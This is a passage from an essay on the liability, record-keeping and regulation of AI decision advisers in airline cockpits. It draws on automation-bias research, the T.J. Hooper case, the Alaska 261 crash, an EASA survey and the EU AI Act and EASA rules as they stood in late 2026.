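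A crew that expects unequal blame for the two kinds of mistake has a reason to follow advice it does not believe. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that the advice is right, and that wrongly following it would be as dangerous as wrongly rejecting it. The pilot should reject it. But suppose the pilot also expects four times as much blame for rejecting right advice as for following wrong advice. The expected blame, in arbitrary units, is:

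reject: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

follow: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

A pilot who thought only of blame would follow the advice whenever it had more than a 20% chance of being right. The airline's manual may still call the advice optional, but in practice it has become close to an order.

An employer can create this pressure without threatening anyone. Penda's comparisons of officers' unresolved warnings probably helped, because most of the warnings were sound. But the comparisons also gave officers a reason to clear even the warnings they thought were mistaken.

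Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, suggest that airlines track how often people override an AI, as an early sign of trouble. Overrides could become rarer because the adviser has improved, because crews have stopped checking it, or because they are afraid to disagree. An airline could use simulator training to check whether crews reject wrong advice, which would help it distinguish these causes. It should calculate the rate for the whole fleet, not for each pilot, because tracking individual pilots would itself discourage disagreement.

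### Could it be negligent not to ask?

An optional adviser also creates a risk for a crew that doesn't consult it. Controllers who tried HAIKU's remote-tower assistant thought it would be most useful when they were very busy, which suggests they might switch it on only at those times. Kirwan points out that if an accident happens while the assistant is off, people will ask whether it could have prevented the accident. Aviation has little experience with this question, because its safety systems are usually on all the time.

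A US appeals court faced a similar question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the US east coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the gale, but the tugs had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court still found the tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

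The case suggests that the first duty would fall on the operator, not the crew, and would be to provide a proven adviser. No adviser is yet proven as the radio was. If one is, a captain who commits to a marginal airport without asking it a question that takes ten seconds could well be negligent. It would be unreasonable to call a crew negligent for not asking when they had only seconds to act, or had no sign that anything was wrong, like the Telluride pilots who missed the low engine speed.

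Airlines should list in advance the few decisions that require consulting the oracle, and state that consulting it is optional for all others. Otherwise an inquiry may afterwards invent a duty to consult that no pilot knew about.

An inquiry would also need to know whether asking the adviser would have helped. Investigators could restore the version that was on board, give it the data from that moment and test it with questions. It would be fairer to use questions from pilots who have not heard the outcome, because the investigators know what went wrong and therefore what to ask. If the adviser identified the danger in only 30 of 100 attempts, the crew's failure to ask probably made no difference.

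### Whose interests the adviser serves

On 31 January 2000, the horizontal stabiliser jammed on Alaska Airlines flight 261 from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco. The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail that pilots adjust to keep the aircraft balanced. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2002 accident report describes how the crew discussed the problem by radio with the airline's maintenance and dispatch staff.

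The captain wanted to divert to Los Angeles. A dispatcher said the airline would accept that for safety reasons, but warned that air traffic restrictions would then delay the aircraft by an hour or more. The captain said he didn't want to hear about delays when he was worried about flying past suitable airports. He then asked for the wind at each airport and chose Los Angeles, where a headwind would reduce the aircraft's ground speed on landing.

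When the crew tried again to move the stabiliser, it came free and put the aircraft into a dive. The pilots regained control, but about ten minutes later the mechanism failed completely and the aircraft fell into the Pacific, killing all 88 people aboard.

The NTSB concluded that dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence the crew to continue to San Francisco, and that the decision to divert was prudent. The plane crashed because the threads of a nut in the stabiliser's mechanism had worn away, not because of the pressure from dispatch. The airline had not lubricated the threads enough, and neither the pilots nor the people advising them knew about the wear.

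The dispatcher who gave the captain the wind reports he needed also raised a commercial consideration he did not want. The captain could tell them apart because the dispatcher mentioned the delay openly. An adviser that combines safety and punctuality in a single ranking would hide the difference. It might, for example, give each airport one penalty point for every 0.1% chance of running off the runway and one for every 20 passengers who would miss a connection.

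| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an overrun | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Missed connections | 0 | 100 |
| Penalty for risk | 5 | 1 |
| Penalty for connections | 0 | 5 |
| Total (lower is better) | 5 | 6 |

The adviser recommends Airport A, although an overrun is five times as likely there. If the crew sees only "Airport A is best", it isn't told about that risk and so can't object to it.

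COMBI takes account of connections and maintenance contracts, which can conflict with safety. Fuel savings can too, because an aircraft that carries less spare fuel is lighter and burns less but has fewer airports within reach when something goes wrong. Kirwan gives middle managers the job of keeping safety the priority when an assistant makes such trade-offs.

Airlines have legitimate reasons to care about delays and costs, and a crew should know about these when choosing between two equally safe airports. The adviser should rank the options on safety first and show the commercial effects separately. The airline should record who set and who approved any weights the adviser uses, so that an inquiry can question those people as it could question a dispatcher.

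A developer that fears lawsuits may make its adviser warn about everything, so that it can always say it warned the crew. This moves the blame to the crew and makes the important warnings harder to notice among the trivial ones.

### Records of what the crew asked

The NTSB could judge the dispatcher's influence because the cockpit voice recorder captured the conversation. But the recorder kept only about the last half-hour, so the crew's earliest discussions of the fault were lost. Kirwan suggests that an assistant could act as a "living black box" that reproduces the events, exchanges and decisions before an accident.

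A useful record of a safety oracle's advice would include the crew's question, the exact answer on the screen, the data the adviser used and the software version. Yi recommends that AI systems in aviation also record which alternatives they considered and why they chose one. Investigators should treat the recorded reasons with caution, because a language model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses.

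Pilots may ask the AI fewer questions if they know that someone will read them. Suppose a captain asks three times whether the aircraft can continue. A safety investigator might see a careful pilot testing a plan, while a prosecutor might see one who knew the danger and went on. Captains who expect the prosecutor's interpretation could stop asking, or ask only questions that make them look good. Kirwan similarly worries that a pilot who later admits to having considered the AI's advice but preferred their own experience could regret the admission in court.

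Voice recorders raised the same problem, and lawmakers dealt with it partly by limiting who may use the recordings. US law, for example, bars the NTSB from releasing the audio to the public, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Airlines and regulators could protect records of consultations in a similar way. Investigators would have access after an accident, safety staff would see routine questions only with the names removed, and managers would not use the records to assess pilots. On this last point, Kirwan writes that assistants must not act as "snitches".

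An airline that cannot look up an individual's questions may fail to notice a pilot who repeatedly asks the adviser to approve dangerous plans. In serious cases, the airline could let a small group of safety staff and pilots' representatives identify the pilot, as many airlines already do with flight data.

### What aviation professionals accept

In its 2024–2025 survey, EASA asked aviation professionals how comfortable they would be with eight imagined uses of AI, how much they would trust them and whether they would accept them. The uses included support for pilots in go-arounds and working in a team with AI. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, just above the midpoint.

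The finding that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario sounds more hostile than it is. If each person had a 13% chance of rejecting any given scenario, independently of the others, two-thirds would still reject at least one:

1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67

People who reject one use of AI are probably more likely to reject others, so the true average was probably higher than 13%. But the two-thirds figure alone does not show that most professionals oppose AI in the cockpit.

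*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), EASA's report on the survey, lists accountability and threats to people's jobs among the reasons for rejection. Respondents strongly favoured regulation in all eight cases and wanted EASA to take the lead in overseeing it.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating overreliance directly. Its human-oversight article covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when the systems give information or recommendations for human decisions, as a safety oracle does.

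Awareness may do little to reduce the bias, though. The students in Skitka's experiments knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

The article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as safety components in the electricity supply, which could include an adviser in a nuclear control room. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, which could include an adviser in a hospital. An adviser already on the market by the relevant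 date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

In aviation, the high-risk requirements do not bind a cockpit adviser directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that are "safety components". The July regulation extended this duty to more parts of aviation law, and it has applied since 27 July 2026.

The same regulation narrowed the meaning of a safety component. The term covers systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and systems whose failure would endanger people or property, but not those used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience. A safety oracle almost certainly qualifies, because its purpose is to reduce risk. Describing a diversion assistant as an efficiency tool would not exempt it if its failure could endanger passengers. To claim the exemption,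 its developer would have to argue that wrong advice endangers nobody because the crew can reject it, and the experiments on overreliance are strong evidence against that.

EASA's main proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, would turn the Act's high-risk requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people as well as human-AI teaming, so a system that only advises is within its scope. Bailey (2025) explains in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework in the rules for each area of aviation. The overview of its work that EASA prepared for a September conference lists the first proposal but not the second.

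In that overview, EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without that verification. If EASA applied this reasoning to a cockpit adviser, a developer could not avoid scrutiny just by saying that pilots are supposed to check the answers.

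In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in a non-binding 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually within the existing aviation safety system and advises against treating AI as if it were a person. The FAA also belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, but its membership does not commit it to adopting the same rules.

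| Rule or document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover a system that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human-oversight article | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if high-risk; in aviation, only through aviation rules |
| AI Act, duty on the Commission when it writes aviation rules | Applies now | Yes, if the system is a safety component |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal | Yes |
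| EASA's draft concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August | Yes |
| FAA roadmap | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| US rule on the pilot in command | In force | Yes, because it covers every decision on the flight |

The last rule in the table, which is much older than AI, makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. US airline rules also make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning a flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure, so a human adviser on the ground can share legal responsibility for some decisions. An AI adviser can't share that responsibility, and unless regulators assign some of it to the developer or to the airline that installed the system, the captain will remain the easiest person to blame.
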